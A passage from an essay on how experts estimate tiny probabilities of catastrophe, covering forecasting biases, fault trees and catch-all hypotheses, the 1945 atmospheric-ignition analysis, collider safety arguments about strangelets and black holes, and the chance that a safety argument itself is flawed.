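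Yudkowsky's second example was Jeff Kaufman's estimate for cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope that future technology can revive them. Kaufman replied that all his probabilities were conditional on the earlier steps, and that he had left out alternative routes because he thought one route was much more likely than the rest. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman adds that before building his model he had decided how high the probability must be for him to sign up, which is a good precaution against adding steps until the answer looks right. He recommends the method because thinking through the steps helps people avoid the over-optimism that Kahneman and Tversky found in plans. One reply to Yudkowsky's post quotes a participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, who recalled that the top forecasters used the method all the time.

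Another reply raises a problem that labelling the probabilities "conditional" doesn't solve. Kaufman's figures gave about a 3% chance that everything would go well up to and including keeping the body frozen. If it did, there would probably be a reason, such as cryonics having become large and successful, and then somebody would also be more likely to develop the technology for revival. Kaufman had about 30 steps, and hardly anyone could trace all such connections among them.

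The defenders are right that multiplying is valid when people do it properly, and calling it a fallacy can be an excuse for not saying which step is wrong. But the last objection suggests that shorter lists of steps are safer. One possible check is to estimate the probability of several steps directly, as a single event, before looking at their product. Splitting an event into smaller steps shouldn't change its probability, so if the two figures are far apart, at least one of them is wrong.

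Yudkowsky recommends never using the method. That seems too strict for unprecedented catastrophes, because the alternative is often to judge the whole scenario by how plausible it sounds.

### Scenarios that sound too likely

People who judge a scenario as a whole tend to make the opposite mistake. In April 1982 Tversky and Kahneman asked some students for the probability that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than 1,000 people in the following year. They asked others for the probability that an earthquake in California would cause such a flood that year. The second event is one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more probable, but the geometric means of the estimates were 2.2% for the flood and 3.1% for the earthquake and flood.

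Professionals did no better. At a forecasting congress in Istanbul that July, one group put the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983 at 0.14%. A second group put the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations that year at 0.47%. Giving a combination of events a higher probability than one of its parts is called the conjunction fallacy.

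Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it easier to judge how likely an effect is given its cause than how likely the two are together, and that the first figure, which is higher, pulls up their estimate of the second. They found some support for this when they asked students about a man picked at random from a health survey. 58% thought he was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack. Only 29% made the same mistake when the age belonged to a second, unrelated man and so did not help explain the heart attack.

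The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer criticised this line of research in several publications. Kahneman and Tversky replied in *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions* (1996) that people make large errors about frequencies as well as about the probabilities of single events. In the health survey, for example, 65% of respondents still gave the combination the higher figure when the question asked for percentages of the men surveyed.

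Forecasts for the detailed versions were about 1.4 to 3.4 times as high as those for the simple ones. They should have been lower, so the real errors were larger than these factors. Even so, the errors may be smaller than those that multiplication can produce, such as the factor of 330 in the laboratory example.

People can therefore overestimate the probability of a scenario when they hear it as a story and underestimate it when they see the same scenario as a list. Yudkowsky warns against the first error too. In *Burdensome Details*, he worries about futurists whose detailed histories of the future sound plausible even though every added detail makes them less probable.

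Suppose a critic of the laboratory describes a tired technician who tears a glove, catches the virus and infects passengers on a crowded train. Listeners will probably find this more convincing than a bare warning that the virus might escape. A defender could multiply the chances of the tiredness, the tear and the train, and correctly conclude that this exact story is very unlikely. But the disaster is more likely than the story, because it could also happen if the technician took a bus. An estimate of the disaster's probability should multiply only the steps that every version of it requires.

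### Missing branches

Tversky and Kahneman also noticed that people who think in scenarios favour outcomes reached through a series of likely steps and underrate outcomes that can happen in many unlikely ways, such as the failure of a careful plan. Engineers try to catch these with a fault tree, a diagram that starts from a failure and branches into its possible causes, often with a last branch for "all other problems". The analyst estimates the probability of each branch and combines the estimates.

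In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) tested how well people notice branches missing from a tree of possible reasons a car won't start. *Biases in Evaluation of Evidence*, a chapter from a CIA book for intelligence analysts, describes the version they gave to experienced mechanics. One group saw a tree with seven main branches, including the battery, the fuel system, vandalism and "all other problems", and divided 100 imaginary breakdowns among them. Another group did the same with three of the branches missing. The breakdowns from those branches should all have moved to "all other problems", but that category grew only half as much as it should have. People who weren't mechanics did worse.

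Fischhoff and colleagues also found that people judged a cause more important when the diagram showed it as two branches instead of one.

Russo and Kolzow later tried to explain why the missing probability doesn't move to "all other problems". In *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (1994), they found that the main reason was availability, meaning that people overlook causes that don't readily come to mind. Uncertainty about which branch a cause belonged to sometimes contributed.

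Tversky and Koehler's *Support Theory* (1994) offers a more general account, in which people assign probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. "Death in a traffic accident, by drowning, by electrocution or in any other accident" covers the same deaths as "death in an accident", but people tend to give it a higher probability. Tversky and Koehler call listing the possibilities in this way "unpacking".

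Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, found the effect in hospital doctors. They described a young woman with pain in the lower right of her abdomen and asked for the probabilities of two diagnoses and of "none of the above". The doctors gave "none of the above" an average of 50%. Other doctors saw the same case with three more diagnoses listed, including appendicitis. They gave those three and the new "none of the above" a total of 69%, although together these covered the same possibilities as the first group's "none of the above".

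Unpacking "all other causes" of a catastrophe as far as possible may lead an analyst to overestimate its probability. Redelmeier and colleagues advise unpacking broad categories, but they also found that separate estimates can add up to too much. They asked four groups of doctors about a man with a heart attack. Each group estimated the probability of a different outcome, such as dying in hospital or living for more than ten years. Exactly one of the four outcomes had to happen, yet the average probabilities added up to 164%. Someone who lists 20 ways for a laboratory to cause a pandemic, judges each separately and adds up the probabilities may exaggerate the danger in the same way.

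Unpacking an event into examples doesn't always raise its estimated probability. Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues found in *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment* that listing typical examples had no effect and that listing unusual ones lowered the estimate. A list of bizarre ways for a virus to escape might therefore make an escape seem less likely. The analyst should give the same level of detail to the ways nothing goes wrong, and make sure all the probabilities add up to 100%.

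These distortions might not matter much to someone deciding whether to check the battery first, but they are serious for a near-zero probability. If the listed routes to a catastrophe add up to one in a million and "all other causes" has a probability of one in 10,000, the listed routes make up only about 1% of the total, even though most of the careful work went into estimating them.

### Causes nobody has thought of

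An analyst can unpack "all other causes" only into causes that somebody has thought of. Philosophers use the term "catch-all hypothesis" for the hypothesis that none of the listed explanations is true. Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, illustrate it with a food inspector who orders five dishes at a restaurant and tests them for salmonella. She assumes that each dish has a 1% chance of infection if the kitchen takes the proper precautions and a 20% chance if it doesn't. All five tests are positive. The likelihood ratio favours a careless kitchen by about three million to one, but five infected dishes would be surprising even from a careless kitchen, with a probability of about one in 3,000. The inspector begins to suspect that her test strips are contaminated, which would make every test positive.

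Suppose that one kitchen in ten is careless and that the strips are contaminated one time in a thousand. Before the test, contamination is 100 times less probable than carelessness. But the results are about 3,000 times more probable if the strips are contaminated than if the kitchen is careless, so after the test contamination is about 30 times as probable as carelessness. If the inspector had never thought of contamination, she would have been almost certain that the kitchen was careless.

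The statisticians Leonard Savage and George Barnard argued with Lindley about the catch-all in a discussion published in 1962, which *G.A. Barnard* (2017) reproduces. Savage proposed completing any list of hypotheses with "something else", whose probability he thought was usually hard to define but "definitely very small". Barnard asked how likely a penny is to land heads if "something else" is true. Nobody can say, so there is no likelihood ratio for revising the probability of "something else".

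Lindley replied that he would give the unlisted hypotheses some probability ε and make his other statements conditional on those hypotheses being false. He didn't care what ε was as long as it wasn't one. Barnard pointed out that ε could be anything up to one, and that "choice of letter has an emotional significance", presumably because mathematicians normally use ε for very small quantities.

Lindley's answer lets us compare hypotheses already on the list, because the ratios of their probabilities don't depend on ε. But it isn't enough to support a claim that a catastrophe has a probability of one in a billion, because ε could easily contribute more than that.

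The philosopher Abner Shimony suggested in 1970 that the catch-all should have no numerical probability. Wenmackers and Romeijn develop this idea by representing the catch-all with a set of probability assignments. When somebody thinks of a new hypothesis, their method splits it off from the catch-all and leaves the ratios among the older hypotheses' probabilities unchanged. Earman had already discussed a simpler scheme, in which new theories take their probability from the catch-all's share. He objected that later theories would get less and less probability.

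*On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* (2021) found a different fault in Wenmackers and Romeijn's scheme. The scheme loses the standard guarantee that a person's credences will approach the true hypothesis as evidence accumulates. The paper offers a modified scheme that keeps a version of this guarantee.

Leaving out the number may be the most honest course for someone comparing scientific theories. It doesn't help someone deciding whether a risk is acceptable, because they can't compare the total with a limit such as Kent's if part of the risk has no number.

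The history of science gives some reason to doubt that the missing number is always tiny. The philosopher Kyle Stanford argues that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of theories that fitted their evidence well and that later scientists accepted. He calls this the problem of unconceived alternatives. Magnus (2009), in *Inductions, red herrings, and the best explanation for the mixed record*, argues that the problem is not a red herring and thinks it reveals something deep about science. But Stanford's argument is about scientific theories, and a theory can be false without creating a new danger. Engineers still use Newton's mechanics to design bridges, although Einstein's theory has replaced it as an account of gravity.

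For hazards with a history, a better guide is how often accidents have surprised safety reviewers. If earlier reviews had listed the routes of 40 of the last 50 laboratory escapes and missed the other ten, it would be reasonable to give unlisted routes about a quarter as much probability as listed ones. An unprecedented catastrophe has no such history, and picking one in a million for the catch-all because it sounds small would assume the conclusion.

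A claim about a single cause, such as a black hole, avoids the problem of unlisted causes, but the claim that "the collider is safe" covers every cause, including the unlisted ones.

The broader claim needs evidence that doesn't depend on listing causes. Humanity's long survival is such evidence for natural risks, but not for a new technology. For a collider, the Moon's survival under cosmic rays could serve instead. If cosmic-ray collisions are similar enough to the collider's, the Moon's survival is evidence against every way the collider's collisions might be dangerous, including ways no one has described.

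## Arguments from physics: igniting the atmosphere and collider accidents

The Moon's survival is evidence about a collider's safety only if physical theory shows that cosmic-ray collisions there resemble those in the machine. Physicists can also argue without such a record, by showing that a disaster would need more energy than anything available can supply. They made that kind of argument in the 1940s, when some of them feared that an atomic bomb would set the air on fire, and they have used both kinds for colliders.

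### The fear of 1942

In 1942 a small group of physicists met at Berkeley to discuss how to build an atomic bomb. One of them, Edward Teller, asked what the explosion would do to the air, which is nearly four-fifths nitrogen. Very hot nuclei can fuse and release energy. If fusing nitrogen heated the air around it enough to make more nitrogen fuse, the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere.

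Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* reproduces a 1991 interview with Hans Bethe, who headed the theory division at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb. Bethe recalled that J. Robert Oppenheimer, soon to be the laboratory's director, was alarmed and went to see Arthur Compton, who ran the bomb work in Chicago. Bethe meanwhile calculated that the reaction was "incredibly unlikely". Teller soon agreed, and later asked Emil Konopinski to study the problem more fully.

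Before the Trinity test, the first atomic explosion, in July 1945, nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, say that the physicists therefore could not strictly rule out igniting the atmosphere. Compton and Oppenheimer had concluded in 1942 that they needed more experiments, but the test went ahead based on theory.

The best-known statement of that theory is Los Alamos report LA-602, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, by Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller. It was written in August 1946, 13 months after Trinity, so it can't have been the basis for the decision, although the wartime calculations were probably similar. But in October 1945 Teller told the physicist Enrico Fermi that the risk had been greater at the first test than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because they had been extrapolating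 further from known facts at the time of the test.

### Energy gained and energy lost

A fire spreads only if the burning material heats its surroundings faster than the heat escapes. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller compared the rates of heating and heat loss in air at each temperature.

The energy gained depends on how often nitrogen nuclei fuse and how much energy each fusion releases. Physicists express how often they fuse using a cross section, the effective target area that one nucleus presents to another. They measure it in barns (one barn is 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres).

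The hot region loses energy mostly as radiation. Hot nuclei pass energy to the electrons around them, which give off X-rays when nuclei deflect them. Air is transparent to these X-rays, so their energy leaves the hot region instead of sustaining the reaction. For each temperature of the nuclei, the three physicists found the temperature at which the electrons would radiate energy as fast as they received it. They then compared that radiation with the energy from fusion.

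Because they lacked measurements, they chose to exaggerate the danger wherever their knowledge was doubtful:

| Quantity | Assumption | Why it exaggerates the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of fusion | Nuclei fuse whenever they collide hard enough to touch, a cross section of about 2 barns | Some of these collisions would not cause fusion |
| Energy from each fusion | Always 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV) | Other common outcomes release less |
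| Where the energy goes | All of it stays where the fusion happened | Fast fragments would carry some of it away |

Even on these assumptions, losses exceeded gains at every temperature. The ratio of losses to gains, called the "safety factor" in the report, is very large at low temperatures but falls as the air gets hotter, which the report's authors found disquieting. The surviving scan is hard to read, but Wiescher, in *The Manhattan Project and the Development of Nuclear Astrophysics*, quotes the report as giving a lowest value of "only about 1.6 just beyond a 10-MeV temperature". Physicists often give temperatures in units of energy, and 10 MeV is about 116 billion degrees.

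The safety factor of 1.6 is the lowest point on a curve that the three physicists had calculated from unfavourable assumptions. It isn't a probability, and it doesn't mean that Trinity came within 60% of igniting the air. The energy gained is proportional to the cross section, so for fusion to overtake radiation at that point, the true cross section would have to be above 3.2 barns, 1.6 times a figure they had chosen to be too high. If the true value was one barn, the safety factor was 3.2.

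A bomb would also have to heat a large ball of air to this temperature. The most energetic fragments from nitrogen fusion travel about 57 metres through air, so a much smaller ball would lose their energy through its surface. A ball with a radius of 57 metres contains about 4 × 10³¹ nuclei. Heating them to 10 MeV would take the fission energy of more than a thousand tonnes of plutonium, even if all that energy went into the air. The report allows for at most 1% of the energy reaching the air, so the bomb would need more than 100,000 tonnes. About one kilogram underwent fission at Trinity, which was too little by a factor of roughly 100 million.

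That second margin matters more than the 1.6, but it shrinks as bombs get bigger, so the report adds another argument for very large explosions. In a large ball of hot air, many of the X-rays would hit electrons on their way out and gain energy from them, a process that follows from Compton's own work on how light scatters. The X-rays would carry this extra energy away, and the ball would lose more energy as it grew. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the report's summary, which says that this effect would prevent a chain reaction in air even with bombs larger than 1,000 cubic metres.

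The last page is less confident. As Kent notes, it mentions a "distant probability" that the reaction could spread in a more complicated way that the analysis did not cover. It calls for further work because the argument was complex and had no satisfactory experimental basis. According to the same page, even a reaction that died out within a few hundred metres might cause a worldwide catastrophe through its shock and radioactive contamination. The calculation addressed whether burning would spread through the atmosphere, and it gave much less reassurance about explosions of that size in general.

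### Compton's three in a million

The report contains no probability. The figure people usually cite comes from an article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who interviewed Compton in 1959. She wrote that Compton said he would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and that calculation had put it slightly lower. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, a three-in-a-million risk equals about 7,000 expected deaths.

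Kent doubts that any meaningful calculation produced this number. He points out that the report contains no estimate of the risk and nothing from which to derive one. Turning a safety factor of 1.6 into a probability requires estimating how likely the inputs were to be wrong, and by how much, and there is no sign that anyone did this.

Bethe thought that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton. Kent doubts this, because Compton apparently never corrected her, even though her article made him look willing to gamble with everyone's life. Kent guesses that Compton did say what Buck reported, and that he regarded three in a million as roughly the highest risk the war effort could justify. If so, the figure is better evidence of the risk one powerful official would have accepted than of the actual risk.

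The number became public again in 1975, when Horace Dudley, a professor of radiation physics, cited it in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Inside Science quotes Bethe's reply: "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." When Kent asked him about the number through an intermediary in 2000, Bethe called it "far, far too large" and suggested that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head".

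These answers differ slightly. The first is that if the laws of physics are as Bethe believed, no atomic bomb can ignite the air, and chance plays no part. But people in 1945 also had to judge how likely the calculation was to be right. Calling a figure far too large still allows for a smaller one. Bethe may have been entitled to a very small one, and he told Horgan that he was "completely certain" when he watched the test. His only worry was that a part he had helped to design might not work.

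Horgan's note gives the threshold as one in three million, about a ninth of what Buck reported. Readers can catch a similar error in the safety factor by redoing the calculation, but they can't check Compton's figure that way because it isn't based on a calculation.

### Measurements, and a question turned round

The 1946 report recommended experiments, which became more necessary as the United States planned hydrogen bombs and underwater explosions. Water is about a thousand times denser than air and contains hydrogen and oxygen. Before the 1946 tests in the Pacific, the physicist Percy Bridgman, who admitted he knew little nuclear physics, wrote to Bethe that the argument for running even a slight risk of such a catastrophe looked very weak to an outsider. The admiral in charge publicly promised that the bomb would not turn the sea to gas. Wiescher says the admiral was right, because hydrogen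 and oxygen nuclei very rarely fuse and release little energy when they do.

A new machine for measuring fusion started up at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in 1952, seven years after Trinity, and the physicist Alexander Zucker used it to measure how often nitrogen nuclei fuse. According to Wiescher and Langanke, measurements by Zucker and others showed that fusion was less likely than assumed in the 1946 report. They add that a bomb heats the air to only a few million degrees, less than one ten-thousandth of the temperature at which the safety factor falls to 1.6. Wiescher calls Teller's cross section a crude estimate that was probably a reliable upper limit. An upper limit is more useful for a safety argument than a closer estimate that could be too high or too low.

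The difficulty of building a hydrogen bomb was further evidence that an atomic bomb would not ignite the atmosphere. Bethe told Horgan that in 1942 the group thought an atomic bomb might easily ignite liquid deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, but that this turned out to be very difficult. Two nitrogen nuclei repel each other 49 times as strongly as two deuterium nuclei at the same distance, so designers who struggled to ignite deuterium were very unlikely to ignite nitrogen by accident. The episode also shows that these physicists could misjudge fusion, although this mistake made them overestimate the danger to the atmosphere.

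Dudley's article prompted physicists at Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, to re-examine the question. In 1979 two of them, Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, published calculations showing that no explosion could start a nuclear reaction that would spread through the Earth's air or oceans. They also found that igniting the oceans would take 20 times as much deuterium as the oceans contain and a bomb with a yield of 20 million megatons, 400,000 times that of the largest ever exploded. These figures are more informative than the word "impossible" because they show that two separate quantities would have to be wrong by large factors before the conclusion failed.

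This work was not meant to find every effect of bombs on the atmosphere. In Advanced Science News' *Could a nuclear explosion set Earth’s atmosphere on fire?* (2024), Wiescher says that Oppenheimer and his colleagues overlooked the neutrons that a bomb releases, which turn nitrogen into radioactive carbon-14. The tests left a worldwide trace of carbon-14, which proved useful to archaeologists but was a global change to the atmosphere that the ignition calculation did not cover.

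### Three ways a collider might destroy the Earth

Fears about colliders have centred on vacuum decay, strangelets and black holes.

Vacuum decay, the collapse of space into a lower-energy state, is possible if space is now like a ball resting in a hollow partway down a hill. A violent enough collision might push a tiny region into the lower-energy state, and the collapse would spread from there, destroying the Earth and eventually all stable matter it reached.

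Strangelets would contain strange quarks as well as the up and down quarks in ordinary nuclei. Kent lists the five conditions for a "killer strangelet" at the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC):

- strange matter is stable;
- some strangelets with a negative charge are stable enough to last;
- collisions between gold nuclei in the collider can make them;
- a strangelet survives the impacts that slow it down in ordinary matter;
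- it then fuses with one nucleus after another and keeps growing.

The charge matters because a positive strangelet would repel nuclei, which are also positive, while a negative one would attract them. Kent reports that physicists generally find the theoretical arguments against the first three conditions convincing. He thinks the last two would be plausible if the first three held, so multiplying five small probabilities together would overstate the safety.

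If gravity keeps its familiar strength at very short distances, making a black hole by colliding two particles would take about a thousand trillion times the energy of the Large Hadron Collider (LHC). Some theories add extra dimensions of space, which would make gravity much stronger at those distances and might allow the LHC to produce tiny black holes.

### Cosmic rays as natural experiments

In 1983 the physicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees asked whether a new collider might set off vacuum decay. They noted that for billions of years cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have been colliding at higher energies than any machine can reach. They showed that a foreseeable collider was much less likely to trigger the decay than nature was to have done so already, close enough for the effects to have reached us. Nobody could see vacuum decay happen elsewhere and survive, a difficulty that Tegmark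 and Bostrom also had to address.

Strangelets and black holes would leave other worlds visibly damaged or missing, so the argument is more direct for them. CERN's safety group calculated in 2008 that more than 3 × 10²² cosmic rays with at least the LHC's collision energy had struck the Earth since it formed. The group expected the LHC to produce about 10¹⁷ collisions in its whole programme, so nature had run the equivalent of some 300,000 programmes on the Earth alone. The rule of three gives a rough idea of how strong such a record is:

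| Bodies that have survived | Equivalent LHC programmes | Upper bound for one programme |
|---|---|---|
| The Earth | about 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| The Sun, with 12,000 times the surface area | about 4 billion | about 1 in a billion |
| 100 billion stars, if all survived | roughly 10²⁰ | about 3 × 10⁻²⁰ |

The Earth's survival is much weaker evidence that colliders are safe than people tend to assume. The very low bound on the probability of a collider catastrophe comes from the survival of stars. Astronomers haven't checked every star, but they would notice if stars were disappearing at any significant rate.

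All three bounds assume that whatever a cosmic ray makes is as dangerous as what the collider makes, which leaves a gap in the argument. A cosmic ray hits a nucleus that is nearly at rest, so anything heavy they form must keep moving in the ray's direction. At the LHC's collision energy, it would move within about one part in 100 million of the speed of light. A neutral black hole at that speed would pass through the Earth in a twentieth of a second and fly off into space. A strangelet might break up before it could slow down.

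In a collider, two beams meet head-on and their motion largely cancels. Most of the products still move fast, but a few might be slower than 11 kilometres a second, the speed needed to escape the Earth's gravity, and would stay. These slow products matter most, and the Earth's survival under cosmic rays is only weak evidence that they are safe. This weakness doesn't affect the argument about vacuum decay, because the change would spread at almost the speed of light however fast the original particles were moving.

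### The two RHIC studies

Busza et al. and Dar et al. tried to close this gap for strangelets in 1999, before RHIC started. The physicists Sheldon Glashow and Richard Wilson explained at the time that theory needed the support of natural trials because the word "unlikely" was not enough "to assuage our fears of this total disaster".

Busza and colleagues based their bound on the Moon's survival. The Moon has no air to shield it, so heavy cosmic rays can strike heavy nuclei in its surface, much as gold nuclei strike each other at RHIC. The bound depends on assumptions about how collisions make strangelets, how fast the strangelets move and how many survive being slowed down. Dar and colleagues used cosmic rays that collide with each other in space, where some of the strangelets produced would be slow. Stars would eventually sweep these up, and a dangerous strangelet would make a star explode,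 so the observed number of exploding stars limits how often this can happen. This argument doesn't require fast strangelets to survive being slowed down, but it does require strangelets to last long enough to reach a star.

The results depended heavily on such assumptions, which is why Busza and colleagues' bounds span nearly six orders of magnitude. They refined the calculation between the first and second versions of their paper, which lowered all of the bounds tenfold. Dar and colleagues gave a main bound of 2 × 10⁻⁸ and another of 2 × 10⁻⁶ for a slow disaster that took up to a billion years to consume the Earth. Neither group stated how confident one can be in the assumptions, and Kent doubts that any of these figures means much without such a statement.

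In the first version of their paper, Busza and colleagues said that Dar and colleagues' bound was 10⁸ times lower than safety required. Kent points out that a bound 10⁸ times higher would allow a high probability of destroying the Earth within five years. He suspects that Busza and colleagues claimed a "comfortable margin of error" for their own weaker bounds because of a mistake about exponents. On their most cautious early assumptions, the Moon had been exposed to about 10,000 times as many opportunities for disaster as ten years of RHIC would create. If p is the probability that RHIC destroys the Earth, the expected number of killer strangelets at the Moon is about 10,000p, and the Moon's chance of surviving is e^(−10,000p).

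| Probability that RHIC destroys the Earth | Killer strangelets expected on the Moon | Chance that the Moon survives |
|---|---|---|
| close to 1 | 10,000 | practically zero |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 1 in 22,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 37% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 | 90% |

The first row is less reassuring than it looks, because the Moon's survival rules out near-certain destruction, which nobody had proposed, but not the small risks that people were worried about.

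When they withdrew their reassurances, Busza and colleagues also accepted that further pessimistic assumptions could invalidate their bounds, and said that the theoretical arguments were compelling enough on their own. That may well be right, but the public had heard a different argument. Kent understands that the government approved the experiments partly on the basis of the first version. As far as he knew, Brookhaven never sought approval again on the revised argument, and in April 2003 its website still linked to the original.

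He also warns against simply adding the two kinds of argument together. The bounds rely on theory about how strangelets form and move, so if that theory is wrong, the reasons for dismissing strangelets and the evidence from the Moon might both fail.

### Black holes at the LHC

According to Johnson, the argument that black holes at the LHC posed no danger changed several times before the collider started. In 1999 physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. In 2001 two teams showed that the LHC could, if certain theories were true. In 2003 CERN reported that any such black holes would evaporate almost immediately through Hawking radiation, a process that Stephen Hawking predicted in 1974 and nobody has observed in a real black hole. In 2004 a pioneer of the theory of Hawking radiation questioned it, and CERN commissioned new work that did not depend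 on it.

The result was a long paper in 2008 by Steven Giddings, who had been on one of the 2001 teams, and Michelangelo Mangano of CERN. They reasoned in layers, each of which takes over if the one before it fails:

| Reason for safety | What it depends on | What is left if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The LHC can't make black holes | Gravity has its usual strength at short distances | Tiny black holes |
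| They decay at once | Quantum theory, including Hawking radiation | Stable black holes |
| Charged ones would already have stopped inside the Earth and the Sun | Well-tested electrical forces, and the ages of both bodies | Stable, neutral black holes |
| Many neutral ones would grow too slowly to matter | How gravity works with extra dimensions | Stable, neutral black holes that grow fast |
| Fast-growing ones would have destroyed dense stars | The ages of those stars, and the number of cosmic rays that hit them | A danger that this argument cannot exclude |

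A more general argument strengthens the second layer, which relies on Hawking radiation. If two particles can combine to form a tiny black hole, quantum theory generally allows the black hole to break up into particles again, whether or not Hawking's calculation is right in detail.

The third layer is that a black hole made from charged quarks would usually start with a charge, so electrical forces would slow it down in ordinary matter. Even one made by a cosmic ray would stop inside the Earth or the Sun, and both have lasted more than four billion years. Theory predicts that such a black hole would quickly lose its charge, but through a quantum process closely related to the one that would make it evaporate. A dangerous black hole would therefore have to lose its charge without evaporating. Although that combination would be odd, Giddings and Mangano continued their analysis as if it could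 happen.

They calculated how fast a neutral black hole trapped in the Earth would swallow matter. In many of the theories, including those with several extra dimensions, it would take longer to become dangerous than the Sun has left to shine. In the others it could become dangerous sooner, so they needed evidence from stars for those cases.

A white dwarf, the remnant of a star like the Sun, packs about the Sun's mass into a body the size of the Earth. It is dense enough to stop a fast, neutral black hole made by cosmic rays that would fly straight through the Earth, so the survival of white dwarfs provides evidence that the Earth's survival cannot. Once stopped, the black hole would absorb this denser matter and destroy the star much faster than it could destroy the Earth. Astronomers know of white dwarfs far older than the time this would take. Giddings and Mangano had to choose stars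 with weak magnetic fields, because strong ones reduce the energy of incoming cosmic rays, and to allow for uncertainty about which particles the rays contain. Neutron stars are denser still but have powerful magnetic fields, so for these Giddings and Mangano considered black holes that cosmic rays would make in a companion star and that would then hit the neutron star.

Rainer Plaga, an astrophysicist, replied within weeks. He described a black hole that radiates slowly while it takes in matter. It would harm people mainly through the energy it gave off, without having to swallow the planet. He argued that astronomers would not notice such a black hole inside a white dwarf, so the star's survival would not show that the black hole was harmless on Earth. He also proposed precautions for running the collider. Giddings and Mangano answered that his calculation of the radiation contained a basic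 inconsistency, though Johnson notes that they responded to only some of his arguments. In 2009 Roberto Casadio and Benjamin Harms, who had developed the model Plaga used, published a paper with Sergio Fabi that ruled out catastrophic growth in that model. Plaga revised his paper but did not withdraw his objection.

Johnson thinks the shifting rationale looks like reasoning towards a fixed result. He quotes John Ellis, a CERN theorist who worked on the reviews, calling them "a foregone conclusion" because the cosmic-ray argument answers any new speculation. All five members of CERN's 2008 safety group came from its theory division, and Giddings was expecting a visiting position there. Johnson is right that this is a poor way to organise a safety review. The changes in rationale are less damaging than he suggests, because the 2008 case holds even if Hawking radiation does not exist, and outsiders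 can check the ages of white dwarfs. His criticism applies better to 2003, when CERN had one main argument and relied on an effect nobody had observed.

### What made the arguments strong

The margins in the best of these arguments are so large that ordinary mistakes don't affect the conclusion. A bomb designer could be wrong by a factor of a thousand about the energy of the Trinity bomb and still be 100,000 times short of igniting the air. RHIC's weaker strangelet bounds lacked such a margin, and a small change in the assumptions about how strangelets behave moved them by several orders of magnitude. Large margins matter because reviewers can miss even simple errors. Johnson recounts that four engineering reviews missed a simple imbalance of forces in the LHC's magnets, one of which burst during a test in 2007.

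The argument also relied heavily on well-tested theory. During the war, physicists at the University of Notre Dame used a particle accelerator to study how electrons and X-rays lose energy, and Wiescher says that their results confirmed Compton's estimates. The 1946 comparison therefore had experimental support for its treatment of energy loss, and it used an upper limit in place of the missing measurement for energy production. Hawking radiation had no comparable experimental support, although many theorists believed in it.

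Natural trials are most valuable when the theory is less certain, but they have to resemble the feared event in what makes it dangerous. The asteroid impact in Mexico 66 million years ago is weak evidence that a bomb could not ignite the atmosphere. It released about 120 million megatons, six times the energy of Weaver and Wood's hypothetical bomb, without igniting the atmosphere, but it never heated the air to anything near the temperature that nitrogen fusion requires. For the LHC, white dwarfs are a better natural trial than the Earth because they can stop fast collision products that would pass through the Earth.

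The layers of the LHC argument would fail for partly different reasons. For example, an error about Hawking radiation would not affect the evidence from the ages of white dwarfs. But the layers share some assumptions about how gravity behaves at short distances, and the same small community checked all of them, so their chances of failure are not independent and can't simply be multiplied. Ord and colleagues' criticism that the argument itself may be flawed applies to every layer.

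A near-zero probability is harder to defend for mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms whose molecules would be mirror images of those in all known life. Nobody has made one, and biologists know of none in nature, so there is no record of survival like that of the Moon or the white dwarfs. It is also much harder to calculate how a new organism would behave among living things than to calculate the radiation from hot electrons. For years, researchers mostly discussed mirror cells as an interesting long-term goal. In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had hoped to make them, warned in the journal *Science* that they could cause unprecedented harm and that nobody should build them without strong evidence of safety. Scientists' assessments continued to shift up to 2026. The lack of a natural trial doesn't make disaster likely, but before 2024 there was neither a large calculated margin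 nor a record of survival to justify putting the risk at one in a billion.

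## Allowing for the chance that the argument is wrong

A physicist who puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion is normally assuming that the argument behind this stated probability is correct. People deciding whether to allow an experiment need the overall probability, which also covers the chance that the argument is wrong. The two hardly differ for everyday risks but can be orders of magnitude apart for near-zero probabilities, because experts make mistakes far more often than once in a billion arguments.

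### The formula

Ord and colleagues write X for the catastrophe and A for the argument's being sound. The overall probability is then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The stated probability is P(X | A). Suppose it is one in a billion, the argument has a one-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, and the disaster has a one-in-1,000 chance of happening if it is. The overall probability is

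10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶

The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the stated figure. Nearly all of it comes from the second term, so if the disaster did happen, the explanation would almost certainly be a flaw in the argument rather than one-in-a-billion bad luck. Reducing the stated probability to one in a trillion would lower the total by only about 0.1%. Even if experts called the disaster impossible, that would only set the first term to zero, and the total would still be one in a million.

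A mistake could also have made the stated figure too high, but correcting it could lower the figure by at most one in a billion. Correcting a mistake in the other direction could raise it by far more. If the stated probability were near 50%, errors in the two directions could roughly cancel.

### Theory, model and calculation

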